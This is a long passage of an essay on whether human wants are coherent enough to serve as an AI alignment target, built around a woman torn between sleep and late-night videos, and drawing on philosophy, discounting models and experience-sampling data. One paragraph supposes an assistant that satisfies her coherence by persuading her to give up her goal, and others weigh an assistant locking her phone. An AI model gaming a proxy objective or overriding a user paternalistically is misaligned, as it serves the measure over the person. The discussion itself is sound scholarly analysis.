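# Whether human wants are coherent: conflicting impulses, social institutions and the target of AI alignment

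## What it means for wants to be coherent

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with what some person or group wants, intends or values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical part, how to build an aim into a machine so that the machine reliably pursues it, and a normative part, which aim to choose. Both parts are easier if people's wants fit together. If a person's wants conflict, or change from hour to hour or with the wording of a question, it is unclear what an AI system would have to match to count as aligned with her. Most of the vocabulary for discussing whether wants fit together comes from philosophers and economists, who studied the question long before anyone raised it about machines.

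Suppose Ruth, an office worker, gets up at half past six and wants to be asleep by eleven. Most nights she is still awake at half past twelve, watching short videos on her phone. She also supports a bill that would make such apps shut off late in the evening, for her and for everyone else. Her phone has an AI assistant that can open, mute or block any app, and its one standing instruction is to do what she wants. At 11:20 one night, she reaches for the video app. What should the assistant do?

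Gabriel distinguishes six things that such an instruction could mean. The assistant could follow her commands to the letter and play the next video when she taps for it, but literal obedience ruined King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow the intention behind her words, which was to sleep more when she set the phone up on Sunday, though people also form intentions that are ill-informed or harmful. It could follow her revealed preference, meaning the one her behaviour shows, which is to scroll a great deal. Gabriel objects that people often choose what harms them and that they have preferences about how others should live. Ruth's bill, for example, would shut off the phones of people who sleep well. The assistant could follow her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and had the facts. This would remove some mistakes,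 but nobody can observe such preferences directly, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself. It could serve her interests and lock the phone, since sleep is good for her, but stealing may also be in someone's interest, and that does not entitle her to steal. Or it could act on values, doing what it morally ought to do by her standards or society's, but someone would have to decide whose standards to use.

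Most of these readings would usually lead to the same act for a person whose wants fitted together well, but for Ruth they lead to different acts at 11:20 every night.

### Wants, impulses, preferences, intentions

People use "want" for several different states. A want, or desire, inclines a person towards something, whether or not she acts on it or approves of it. Ruth wants to sleep and, at the same time, wants to watch videos. An impulse is a want that pushes her to act immediately, before she has weighed it against others, as when she reaches for the video app before thinking about the morning. A preference ranks one option above another, and she can show it in a choice or state it in words. Ruth shows a preference for videos when she chooses them at midnight, though on Sunday she says she prefers sleep.

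An intention is a settled commitment to do something, and it guides further planning. Once Ruth decides to take the 7:10 train, she sets an alarm and tells a colleague when to expect her. She would not make these plans if she merely wished to catch it. Her values are her beliefs about what is good or worth promoting, for instance that health matters, or that companies should not profit from people's weak moments. A second-order desire is a want about one's own wants, such as Ruth's wish that she did not want the videos. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this notion central to his account of the will. Ruth's support for the bill may draw on all of these, and she may want its effects while disliking the locked screen that produces them.

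### Four kinds of coherence

A person's wants, preferences or intentions are coherent when they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) explains that people can agree that someone's attitudes clash but disagree about which one is unreasonable. For example, a sleep doctor and the owner of a video app could both see that Ruth's attitudes clash and give her opposite advice. Coherent aims can also be bad, since a murderer may plan with perfect consistency.

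Economists care most about coherence in the sense of an orderly ranking. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Completeness fails when she cannot compare two options. Ruth, for example, might be unable to rank a better job in another city against living near her mother. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, a small bonus on top of the salary would make her prefer the job, and it may well not.

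The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) develops in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose Ruth can have one of three plans for the evening: A, phone off at eleven; B, phone off at half past eleven; or C, phone off at one. She prefers A to B, because half an hour of videos isn't worth the lost sleep. She prefers B to C, because one o'clock is far too late. But she prefers C to A, because she would rather have a whole evening of videos than none. Each preference makes some sense on its own. Now suppose a seller offers to swap her plan for another for one euro per swap, and she would pay a euro each time to get the plan she prefers.

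| Ruth holds | The seller offers | She accepts because | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C for €1 | she prefers C to A | €1 |
| C | B for €1 | she prefers B to C | €2 |
| B | A for €1 | she prefers A to B | €3 |

She is back where she started with three euros less, and the seller can repeat the swaps. In Gustafsson's version she pays only for the last swap, but she still loses money and gains nothing.

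The same circle makes it impossible to score her preferences on a scale. If u(X) is the score of plan X, and she prefers whatever scores higher, her choices require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), but no number is greater than itself. If her preferences have no circles or gaps, such scores are possible. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets out how adding two axioms about gambles (independence and continuity) gives expected utility theory, which can describe a person as choosing whatever has the highest expected score.

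A sensible person might see the third swap coming and refuse the first, but *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a scheme that works even on someone who reasons backwards from the last trade, provided that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at every point that rational moves could reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that a money pump only reveals an irrationality that was already there, since the loss is hypothetical and only someone who knew the victim's whole mind could inflict it. That seems right, and it means transitivity needs some other defence. In practice, people break the standard rules fairly often. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study of two decision experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational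 preference do not allow.

Ruth's preferences are more likely to be unstable than circular. On Sunday afternoon she ranks sleep above videos, and at midnight on Wednesday she ranks videos above sleep. Each ranking is orderly, but stable preferences would stay the same over time and across different wordings of the same choice. Her answers could also change with the wording. If a pollster asks whether the law should protect people's sleep, she says yes at once, but if he asks whether the government should switch off people's phones, she hesitates, though the bill is the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count it among the systematic ways in which people depart from models of rational choice.

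Ruth can change her ranking without being incoherent. If she moves to the night shift, she has good reason to rank eleven o'clock differently. Some philosophers hold that incoherence is only a clash between attitudes a person has at one time, so her ranking on Sunday cannot be incoherent with her ranking on Wednesday. Even on that view, instability would be bad for her, because staying up until midnight leaves her with less sleep by half past six. *The Politics of the Self* treats stability as a good that people need because their earlier and later selves interfere with each other, and compares it to the agreement on norms that people need with one another.

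According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is means-end incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. This condition is narrow. Someone who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly is not incoherent if she could go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth need not intend the pain she knows it will cause, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends it to hurt. And a new doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, if she trusts that she will when the time comes.

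So Ruth is coherent at noon, when she intends to sleep at eleven but has not decided what to do with her phone. She is incoherent at five to eleven if she still intends to sleep at eleven, believes she can do so only by leaving the phone in the kitchen, and does not intend to leave it there. On what philosophers call the wide-scope reading, the requirement is only that she not hold this combination, so she can satisfy it either by deciding to leave the phone in the kitchen or by giving up her intention to sleep. If she gives up the intention, she will be coherent but just as tired the next day. An assistant that aimed only at her means-end coherence could therefore succeed by persuading her to stay up.

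A person endorses her wants on reflection if she would stand by the wants that move her after thinking about them. Ruth doesn't endorse her midnight want, because she wishes it gone. Akrasia is a related failure, in which someone believes that she ought, all things considered, to do something but doesn't intend to do it. Someone's wants could also fall short only in lacking endorsement. For example, a smoker might never waver in ranking cigarettes above health, always buy a new packet before the old one runs out, and hate all of it.

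### Why conflict is not yet incoherence

Even so, wanting two things that cannot both be had is not in itself a fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued this by comparing desires with beliefs in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", which appears in *Problems of the Self*. Suppose a man believes that a certain person became a Minister in October 1964 and that the same person is a Conservative. The two beliefs do not contradict each other, but they cannot both be true, because no Minister who took office then was a Conservative. When the man learns this, at least one of his beliefs weakens. To believe something is to believe it true, so finding out that two beliefs cannot both be true is already a step towards giving one up. Finding out that two desires conflict does not in itself weaken either of them. When Ruth notices that she cannot both watch until one and sleep at eleven, she still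 wants to do both.

According to Williams, most conflicting desires conflict because of circumstances, not because they are logically inconsistent. He gives the example of a thirsty, lazy man in a comfortable chair, with the drinks elsewhere. The man may say that he wants both to stay seated and to get up, but his underlying desires are to stay seated and to have a drink. He can satisfy both if someone brings him one. Ruth's conflict also depends on her circumstances. On a Friday with no alarm set, she wants just what she wanted on Thursday, but she can watch until one and sleep until nine without conflict. When a person both wants and dislikes the same thing, Williams suggests imagining it without the features she dislikes, which usually removes the conflict. He admits that this doesn't work in every case. He also limits the claim to non-moral desires, since a person can desire something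 for the same feature she morally objects to. If Ruth thought idle amusement wrong in itself, she would still have a conflict on Friday.

Conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire also differ after the person has decided. Someone who decides that a belief is false no longer has it, except in odd cases. A rejected desire can return as a desire for something similar or as regret, and having had the desire is enough to explain the regret. Williams grants that a rational person will sometimes discourage a desire that keeps frustrating the others. But he thinks that some ancient moralities went too far by cutting desire to a minimum, and that someone who pursues coherence this way may have hardly any life left to make coherent. This matters for the assistant because the quickest way to make Ruth's wants consistent would be to reduce their number.

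Intentions must meet a stricter standard than desires. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) observes that people plan. They decide things in advance, sometimes between options that attract them equally, and rely on those decisions to coordinate what they do later, both on their own and with other people. A plan can support this coordination only if the person could carry out all of it, given her beliefs about the world. Bratman therefore asks that intentions be "strongly consistent", meaning that it should be possible to combine them all into one plan that fits her beliefs. Desires need not be consistent in this way. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he has time for only one, but he would be making a mistake if he intended to do both.

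The demand for consistency does not apply even to what a person tries to do. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets, and he knows this. Aiming at both is still sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one, but intending to hit both would be irrational. Bratman concludes that a person can aim at something, and even do it intentionally, without having strictly intended it. An observer who saw only the player's hands could easily conclude, wrongly, that he intends to hit each target.

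In *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, Bratman (2016) challenges his own view by asking why plans should meet a stricter standard than wishes. People often want an end without wanting the means, and he asks why it is worse to plan that way. He also asks why it is not bad faith to stick to a plan only because one made it earlier. Sceptics suspect that the supposed norms amount to a taste for mental tidiness. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) answers that planning is useful, but that usefulness alone does not explain why the norms bind in each particular case. In his view, they bind because consistency and stability are part of what it is for a planner to govern herself, at one time and over time. If he is right, a plan that Ruth made on Sunday has some claim on her on Wednesday night that a Sunday wish would not have. He describes his view as "a modest plan conservatism",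 which leaves open how strong that claim is.

### How preference data enter AI training

Developers train AI systems partly on preference data, which are human judgements of which of two AI outputs is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the chosen ones tend to score higher. They then adjust the AI system by trial and error towards high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and uses the comparisons themselves to adjust the system. Li notes that some developers use preferences generated by language models instead of human ones. To infer scores from choices, developers need a model of how people choose. In the most common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise, the probability that a person picks option c is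 proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c to her and β measures how reliably she chooses by expected utility. If two answers differ by one unit of utility and β is 1, she picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the worse answer approaches zero. The formula allows for mistakes, but only as random deviations from a single utility scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the practice treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. If Ruth compared answers about bedtime on Sunday and again at midnight on Wednesday, developers using a reward model of this kind would fit one set of scores to both sessions.

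### Four views of what there is to align with

One view is that stable wants lie beneath the conflict, hidden by haste, habit or ignorance. On this view, an AI should work out what Ruth would prefer with full information and careful reflection, which is called her idealised preference, and serve that.

A second view holds that people construct many of their preferences as they answer or choose, from whatever the question and the situation bring to mind. If so, there may be no earlier ranking for an AI to discover, and how it asks Ruth partly determines what she prefers.

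Other writers hold that much of the coherence in Ruth's wants comes from outside her, from institutions and norms. Institutions are lasting rules with ways of enforcing them, and norms are shared expectations that people uphold by approval and disapproval. On this view, office hours, closing times and other people's opinions help make Ruth's wants coherent, so an AI that learns her wants is also learning the effects of those arrangements.

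The last view is that AI should follow norms or shared values instead of anyone's wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, would have stakeholders agree on standards for a good assistant and then align the assistant with those standards.

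## How one person comes to want incompatible things

Plato, in the *Republic*, explained inner conflict by dividing the soul. He assumed that the same thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same part of itself and towards the same object. A thirsty man who refuses a drink seems to break this principle, since he wants to drink and holds back at once. Plato concluded that the man's soul has at least two parts: appetite, which wants the drink, and reason, which forbids it. He added a third part, spirit, the seat of anger and pride, because of a story about Leontius, who saw some corpses outside the walls of Athens and longed to look at them. Leontius covered his face in disgust, but at last ran up to the corpses, cursing his eyes. Plato thought that because Leontius was angry with his own appetite, the anger must come from a different part of his soul.

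Dividing the mind into parts identifies which wants conflict, but doesn't explain why a person's preference changes when it does. Ruth has both an appetite for videos and reasons to sleep all week, yet her ranking of the two reverses between Sunday and Wednesday night. Many later theories, including Freud's, also divide the mind, but the best-known explanation of the timing starts from a single way of valuing rewards.

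### Why the nearer reward wins

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, developed this explanation from the 1970s on and returned to the subject in *Willpower with and without effort* (2021). People usually value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. In Ainslie's model, the present value of a reward is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is its value on arrival, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. The curve is a hyperbola, which falls fast at first and slowly later. If k is 1 per day, making someone wait a day for a reward she could have had now halves its value to her. If the reward is already ten days off, an extra day takes away only about 8 per cent.

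Suppose a person with this k can have 50 units on a certain date, or 100 units five days after it.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 units | Value of 100 units, five days later | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.55 | 6.25 | the larger |
| 6 | 7.14 | 8.33 | the larger |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| 2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | the smaller |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 | the smaller |

She switches to preferring the smaller reward four days before it arrives. She has learned nothing new, and both delays have shrunk by the same number of days, but the value of the smaller reward rises faster. Over the ten days it grows elevenfold, while the value of the larger reward grows less than threefold. The reversal doesn't happen with every pair of rewards. If the larger reward were more than 300 units, she would still prefer it at the last moment.

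Economists traditionally assume exponential discounting instead, in which a reward keeps the same fraction d of its value for each day of waiting, so that V = A·d^D. The larger reward is then worth (100·d^(D+5))/(50·d^D) = 2d^5 times as much as the smaller. D cancels out, so her preference doesn't depend on how far away the two rewards are. If d is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.18 and she prefers the larger reward on both Sunday and Wednesday. If d is 0.8, the ratio is about 0.66 and she is impatient enough to prefer the smaller one on both days. *Procrastination Talk* (2014) gives an example in weeks, in which someone who prefers 10 units now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26.

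The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people who don't discount the future at a constant rate will want to revise their own plans. He thought it rational for them to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he told his crew to tie him to the mast. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, argue that a change of preference alone isn't a reason to do this. They imagine a man who shops at three in the afternoon, when he prefers fish, but who prefers meat at dinner time. Knowing that he will change his mind doesn't tell him which to buy. Another man always orders too much in restaurants, because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, and he would order the right amount if he telephoned in the afternoon. He has a reason to bind himself, but only because he already regards his afternoon preference as the right one.

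Ruth's assistant could use Ainslie's formula to predict when she will switch, but not to decide which preference to serve. The same problem arises in politics. *Procrastination Talk* lists paternalism, and even some coercive policies, as things that present bias (giving extra weight to whatever is immediate) might justify. Ruth's bill is a policy of this kind, and defending it on these grounds means favoring Sunday's preferences.

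### Bargaining with later selves

Ruth sometimes puts the phone down without any lock. Ainslie explains such willpower as bargaining between a person now and the same person later. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes someone like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning to be productive in the evening but prefers a drink by the afternoon. Once he has seen this happen often enough, he can expect it, and his problem is how to get through the afternoon.

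Ainslie calls his solution a private side bet, which Shefrin and Thaler illustrate with a dieter tempted by doughnuts. One doughnut has no noticeable effect on her weight, so each time she is tempted, the pleasure seems worth it. But she may come to see today's choice as a precedent, believing that if she eats this doughnut, she will eat the later ones too. She then compares the pleasure of one doughnut with the weight she would gain from a lifetime of them.

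To see how this could work for Ruth, suppose that an evening of videos is worth 50 to her immediately, that a rested day is worth 80 but comes a day later, and that k is again 1 per day. If she considers only Monday night, she chooses the videos, because they are worth 50 to her then and the rested day is worth 40. But suppose she believes she will repeat Monday's choice on all five work nights. Seen from Monday, five evenings of videos are worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 + 10, or about 114, and five rested days are worth 40 + 26.7 + 20 + 16 + 13.3, or 116, so she goes to bed. Considering the nights together would not change an exponential discounter's choice, because the ratio between the two values would be the same for every night.

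Nobody enforces this bargain. It holds as long as Ruth expects to keep it, and her main evidence is what she has done so far. If she watches until one on Tuesday, she has less reason to expect an early night on Wednesday, and so less to lose by watching again. Ainslie accepts that, on his account, nobody can predict a person's choices from her incentives alone, because they also depend on what she expects to do. Two people with the same k and the same phone could settle into opposite habits. An assistant that reminded Ruth of Tuesday's lapse might therefore change her choice on Wednesday.

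### The planner and the doer

Discounting explains why preferences change over time. Shefrin and Thaler also wanted to model conflict at a single moment, when a person does one thing while wishing she were doing another. They treat the individual as an organisation with one planner and a separate doer for each period of her life. Doer t chooses consumption in period t, c_t, and cares only about the immediate pleasure it brings, Z_t(c_t). The planner cares about the pleasures of all the doers and ranks whole lives by V(Z_1, Z_2, …, Z_T), but does not control consumption directly. Total spending cannot exceed lifetime income, so the doers compete for the same money. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend it at once.

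In a later lecture published by Chicago Booth, Thaler says the planner can either commit in advance by removing options or make the doer feel guilty. He began thinking about this as a graduate student, when he put out a bowl of cashews before dinner and his guests quickly ate half of it. He hid the bowl in the pantry, and they thanked him. As economists, they then wondered why they were glad, since standard theory holds that having more options cannot make anyone worse off. Guilt might also have stopped them, but Thaler says it "acts as a tax on consumption" and spoils some of the pleasure of each nut.

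A simple example shows how guilt can restrain spending but take away more pleasure than a rule does. Suppose a student has €900 for three months, and her pleasure in any month is the square root of what she spends. If she spends everything in the first month, her total pleasure is 30. If her bank has a rule that releases only €300 a month, the total is about 52. If she relies on guilt instead, it takes away pleasure in proportion to her spending. Suppose she feels just enough guilt to stop at €300 in each of the first two months, which halves her pleasure in those months. In the last month she has no later spending to protect, so she spends the remaining €300 without guilt. Her total is about 35, which is more than with no restraint but far less than with the rule.

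People don't always use rules, because rules often need an outsider to enforce them and can't allow for every legitimate exception. Rules can also be easy to evade, as when someone buys an annuity and then borrows against it. Still, Shefrin and Thaler point out that people have long paid for rules. Christmas clubs, which held customers' savings until December, were popular even though they paid no interest for many years. Ordinary savings accounts offered better terms, so Shefrin and Thaler conclude that customers valued the clubs as a means of self-control.

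### One agent or several

Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as though they had two sets of preferences, although their planner-doer model, taken literally, puts many decision-makers inside one person. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of Thaler's prize-winning work in economics, also describes a single individual who is both planner and doer. Shefrin (2025) calls the planner and doer "systems" and presents the model as a forerunner of Daniel Kahneman's two-system account of thinking.

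In Ainslie's account, a person with a single discount curve can want incompatible things, because that curve leads her to rank the same rewards differently as they come closer. The account needs no planner or separate faculty of will. The successive selves he describes are the same person at different times. Any order in her conduct comes from the bargains these selves reach, and none of them has authority over the rest.

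These accounts have different implications for aligning an AI with a divided person. In the planner-doer model, the planner has consistent preferences over everything the doers might get, so an assistant could try to work out what the planner wants and help bring it about. In Ainslie's account, Ruth on Sunday is only one more party to the bargain, and her preferences for the week reflect how it looks from Sunday. Some writers on AI go further and treat a person as a collection of parts whose wants someone has to add up. The planner-doer model gives the assistant a clear set of preferences to serve, but only because Shefrin and Thaler assume a planner, and the man choosing between fish and meat has no obvious planner to consult.

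### Objections to the hyperbolic curve

Critics doubt that the hyperbola describes choice in general, partly because people may take the sooner reward when they don't trust the later one to arrive. The economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, whom Shefrin and Thaler quote, gave three reasons why people undervalue the future: lack of imagination, weakness of will and the uncertainty of life. Uncertainty alone can produce what looks like a reversal. Suppose a person doesn't discount time at all but thinks that any promised payment has a 60 per cent chance of falling through. She will take 50 in cash over a promise of 100 in five days, because the promise is worth 40 to her. If she chooses ten days earlier, when both payments are promises, she will prefer the 100, because it is still worth 40 to her and the 50 is worth 20.

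One commentary on Ainslie's *Précis of Breakdown of Will* argues that decisions about larger sums of money or public policy are better described as having a front-end delay, meaning that even the sooner option comes after a wait. A family choosing a mortgage, for example, seldom gets anything the same day. If the commentary is right, experiments that offer immediate cash are a poor guide to such decisions.

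A defender of hyperbolic discounting can reply that distrust doesn't explain why people limit their own options. Thaler's guests had no doubt the cashews would still be there in ten minutes, and they were glad when he took the bowl away. I find this persuasive evidence of a self-control problem, but it doesn't show that the discount curve is a hyperbola.

The man who orders too much at the restaurant is reacting to hunger and smells as well as to the closeness of dinner, which suggests another cause. If smell makes him order too much, he should order sensibly at dinner time in a room far from the kitchen, but if only the closeness of dinner matters, he should order too much there as well.

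Economists also disagree with Ainslie about the shape of the curve, and many use a simpler version that multiplies the value of every delayed reward by a constant, β, and otherwise discounts exponentially. With β at 0.4 and no other discounting, a person prefers 50 units now to 100 in five days, by 50 to 40, but at any earlier time she prefers the 100, by 40 to 20. She switches only when the 50 is available immediately, rather than four days ahead as she does with Ainslie's curve. Ainslie replies that such curves explain self-control from within poorly. He defends the pure hyperbola because its long tail leaves distant rewards with enough value to motivate bargains like Ruth's. The dispute is unresolved, but both curves produce the reversal that keeps Ruth up.

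### How often wants conflict in daily life

In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) measured how often people's desires conflict with their other goals. They gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, handheld devices that beeped at seven random moments within a 14-hour window each day for a week. At each beep, participants said whether they had a desire or had had one in the past half hour. If so, they reported what it was for, how strong it was, how far it conflicted with their personal goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it at least in part. Participants answered about 92 per cent of the beeps and described 7,827 desires.

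About 47 per cent of these desires conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and about 20 per cent conflicted "quite" or "highly". Participants tried to resist 42 per cent of all desires. They acted on 70 per cent of the desires they didn't resist and on 17 per cent of those they did. Because they also didn't act on 30 per cent of unresisted desires, presumably often for lack of opportunity, willpower can't be credited with all of the 83 per cent of resisted desires they didn't act on. Strong desires were no more likely than weak ones to conflict with a goal, but they were harder to resist. People who resisted acted on an estimated 26 per cent of the desires they had rated "irresistible" and 11 per cent of the weakest.

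Ruth's struggle over sleep is typical, though sleep is often the temptation rather than the goal. UChicago News' *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist* reports that sleep and leisure were the most problematic desires, because they clashed with work and other obligations. Sleep is Ruth's goal at midnight, when the videos tempt her, but it becomes the temptation at her desk the next afternoon. So an assistant could not permanently sort her wants into impulses to block and goals to protect.

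People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker desires and less conflict, and they resisted less often and no more successfully than others. Wenzel et al. (2026) cite this result in *Beyond Resistance* as evidence against the common view that self-controlled people are unusually good at resisting temptation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that such people use habit and foresight to avoid tempting situations, which resembles the planner's use of rules more than its use of guilt.

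The presence of other people also affected what participants did. With others present, they acted on 18 per cent of the desires they resisted, compared with 26 per cent when alone. They were less likely to resist a desire if someone nearby was already doing what they wanted to do. Neither situation noticeably changed how strong their desires were or how much conflict they felt.

These figures depend on what participants noticed and were willing to report. Someone who resisted a cigarette before the beep and smoked it ten minutes later counted as a success, so the true failure rate may be higher, as Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge. People also differ in how readily they see a conflict. Women reported more conflict than men, although outside raters judged the kinds of desire women reported to be less problematic. Answering the questions may also have changed behaviour, since Shefrin and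 Thaler note that simply tracking a habit often helps people cut down. The participants were 25 years old on average and nearly three-quarters were students, so the percentages may not hold for older people or other places. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to resist, so it is hard to say how much of the drop from 70 to 17 per cent was due to resistance.

Even with a generous allowance for error, conflict among wants is an ordinary part of the day. A week of reports can't show, however, whether the same wants keep conflicting in the same way. Ruth might choose videos over sleep at the same hour every night, and an assistant could then learn the pattern. But Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people often settle conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on the circumstances, the company and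 how someone presents the issue, even though they also seem to want their ethical views to be consistent.

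## The view that stable wants lie beneath the conflict

If Ruth settles the same conflict differently on Monday and Thursday, her wants may still be the same on both nights. What she must give up for each option may have changed, or how much she knows about it. Stigler and Becker (1977) defend an extreme form of this idea in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that tastes stay the same over time and hardly differ between people. When behaviour changes, they want economists to look for a change in prices or incomes, where "price" includes a person's time and skill.

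### Fixed tastes and changing prices

In their theory, people want goods such as concert tickets and headphones only as a means to other things, such as the appreciation of music, which they produce by combining goods with time and skill. Shops don't sell musical appreciation, but it has what economists call a shadow price, the cost to a person of producing one more unit.

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same and he gets better at listening. Suppose he values an hour of his time at €20. As a beginner he gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of Mozart, so each unit costs him €10. After a year he gets 5 units from an hour, so each unit costs him €4, and he consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen.

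Whether he also spends more hours listening depends on how strongly he responds to the price. If the amount he wants varies with 1/price², the fall from €10 to €4 multiplies it by 6.25. Since each hour yields 2.5 times as much as before, he goes from, say, two hours a week to five. If the amount varies only with 1/√price, it grows by 58 per cent and his listening falls to about an hour and a quarter. In the full model the shadow price is

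π = w/MP − A

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour yields, and A is the value of the time that today's practice will save him later. A shrinks towards zero as he nears the end of his life, so young people have an extra reason to practise.

Heroin works the other way round, because each dose lowers the user's later capacity for euphoria. If a dose comes to yield half as much, the price of euphoria doubles. A user whose demand for euphoria varies with 1/√price then settles for about 71 per cent as much as before, but takes about 41 per cent more heroin to get it. An observer would think he wants heroin more than he used to, though his tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker add that if he accurately foresaw all this and still chose heroin, stopping him would make him worse off. By that reasoning, an assistant that locked Ruth's phone would harm her if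 she knew how tired she would be.

They treat habit, advertising and fashion in the same way. A shopper who keeps going back to one supplier avoids having to search for another. Old people adapt less than young people to a new economy because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new ways. An advertisement changes what a buyer believes she will get from a product. Fashionable people always want social distinction, and only the clothes that provide it change.

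The handbook chapter *Demand* describes Italian survey data that fit the music example. People who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. But people who already loved music may have been more likely to take up an instrument.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its predictions are. They complain that economists who appeal to changing tastes can explain anything. But economists who appeal to skill have nearly as much freedom, because they can seldom measure how good someone is at listening to music. Their method could also help predict the demand for cigarettes even if smokers had no fixed tastes for an AI to serve.

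Ruth's case is also hard for Stigler and Becker to explain. On Sunday and again at midnight on Wednesday, she compares the same night's videos with the same night's sleep. Her skill as a viewer has hardly changed in between, so it probably doesn't explain why her preference reverses. Ainslie would explain the reversal by how steeply she discounts delayed rewards. Stigler and Becker hold that stable preferences, applied consistently, leave no room for discounting the future, and say they know of no significant behaviour that such discounting has helped to explain. Thaler's guests, who were glad to lose the cashews, look like a counterexample.

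### Discovering what one already wanted

A more modest version of the view allows that people may at first be wrong about their own preferences. The economist Charles Plott called it the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In Sugden's summary (*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, 2024), each person has coherent preferences, but biases can distort her choices when a task is unfamiliar. With enough practice and enough at stake, her choices come to reflect those preferences.

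*Preference Discovery* gives the example of celeriac, which one author had not eaten until a few years before writing the paper and had expected not to like. Someone with that expectation can avoid celeriac for life, and her shopping will not show that she would have enjoyed it. If Plott's hypothesis is right, an assistant should trust Ruth's practised choices more than her first ones, and sometimes encourage her to try new things.

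The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from the economist John List, who studied traders in sports memorabilia. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. List gave each participant one of two items of similar worth at random, then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. People usually swap much less often in such experiments, but *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2010) reports that List's most experienced dealers did not favour the item they already held.

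It is less clear what the dealers had learned. Comparing dealers with casual collectors can't by itself rule out that people who part easily with their possessions are more likely to become dealers. Engelmann and Hollard distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that the second matters more. If so, a dealer swaps readily because he has stopped worrying about trades, and he may have known all along which item he liked. That would still support the idea of an underlying preference, but experience would have taught him about markets rather than about his own wants. Experience also did not remove every anomaly. In another study, List found that professional card dealers made "more is less" errors, in which people value a set of cards below a smaller set that it includes.

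The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott's approach explained rational choices by rationality and used psychology only to explain mistakes. He compared it to a theory of vision that explained illusions but took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. So Ruth's choices need explaining even when they are orderly. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, object that a defender of the hypothesis can always respond to contrary results by saying that the participants needed more practice.

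### Whether prices reveal valuations or pull on them

Experimenters have tried to get round this difficulty by giving people a lot of practice in small markets. They often measure the gap between the least a person would accept to give up a thing and the most she would pay to get it. The gap is usually too large for standard theory to explain, but it tends to shrink with repeated trading. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) sets out two explanations for the shrinking. People may be learning to act on preferences they already had, or the market price may be pulling their valuations towards itself, an effect the paper calls shaping.

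Shaping can close the gap even if nobody discovers anything. Suppose five people bid for a mug, and the highest bidder buys it at the second-highest bid. Five others each offer to sell a mug, and the one asking the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. In the next round, everyone moves their bid or asking price halfway towards the price they just saw.

| | First round | Price | Second round | Middle value |
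|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' bids (€) | 9, 7, 5, 4, 2 | 7 | 8, 7, 6, 5.50, 4.50 | rises from 5 to 6 |
| Sellers' asks (€) | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | falls from 8 to 7 |

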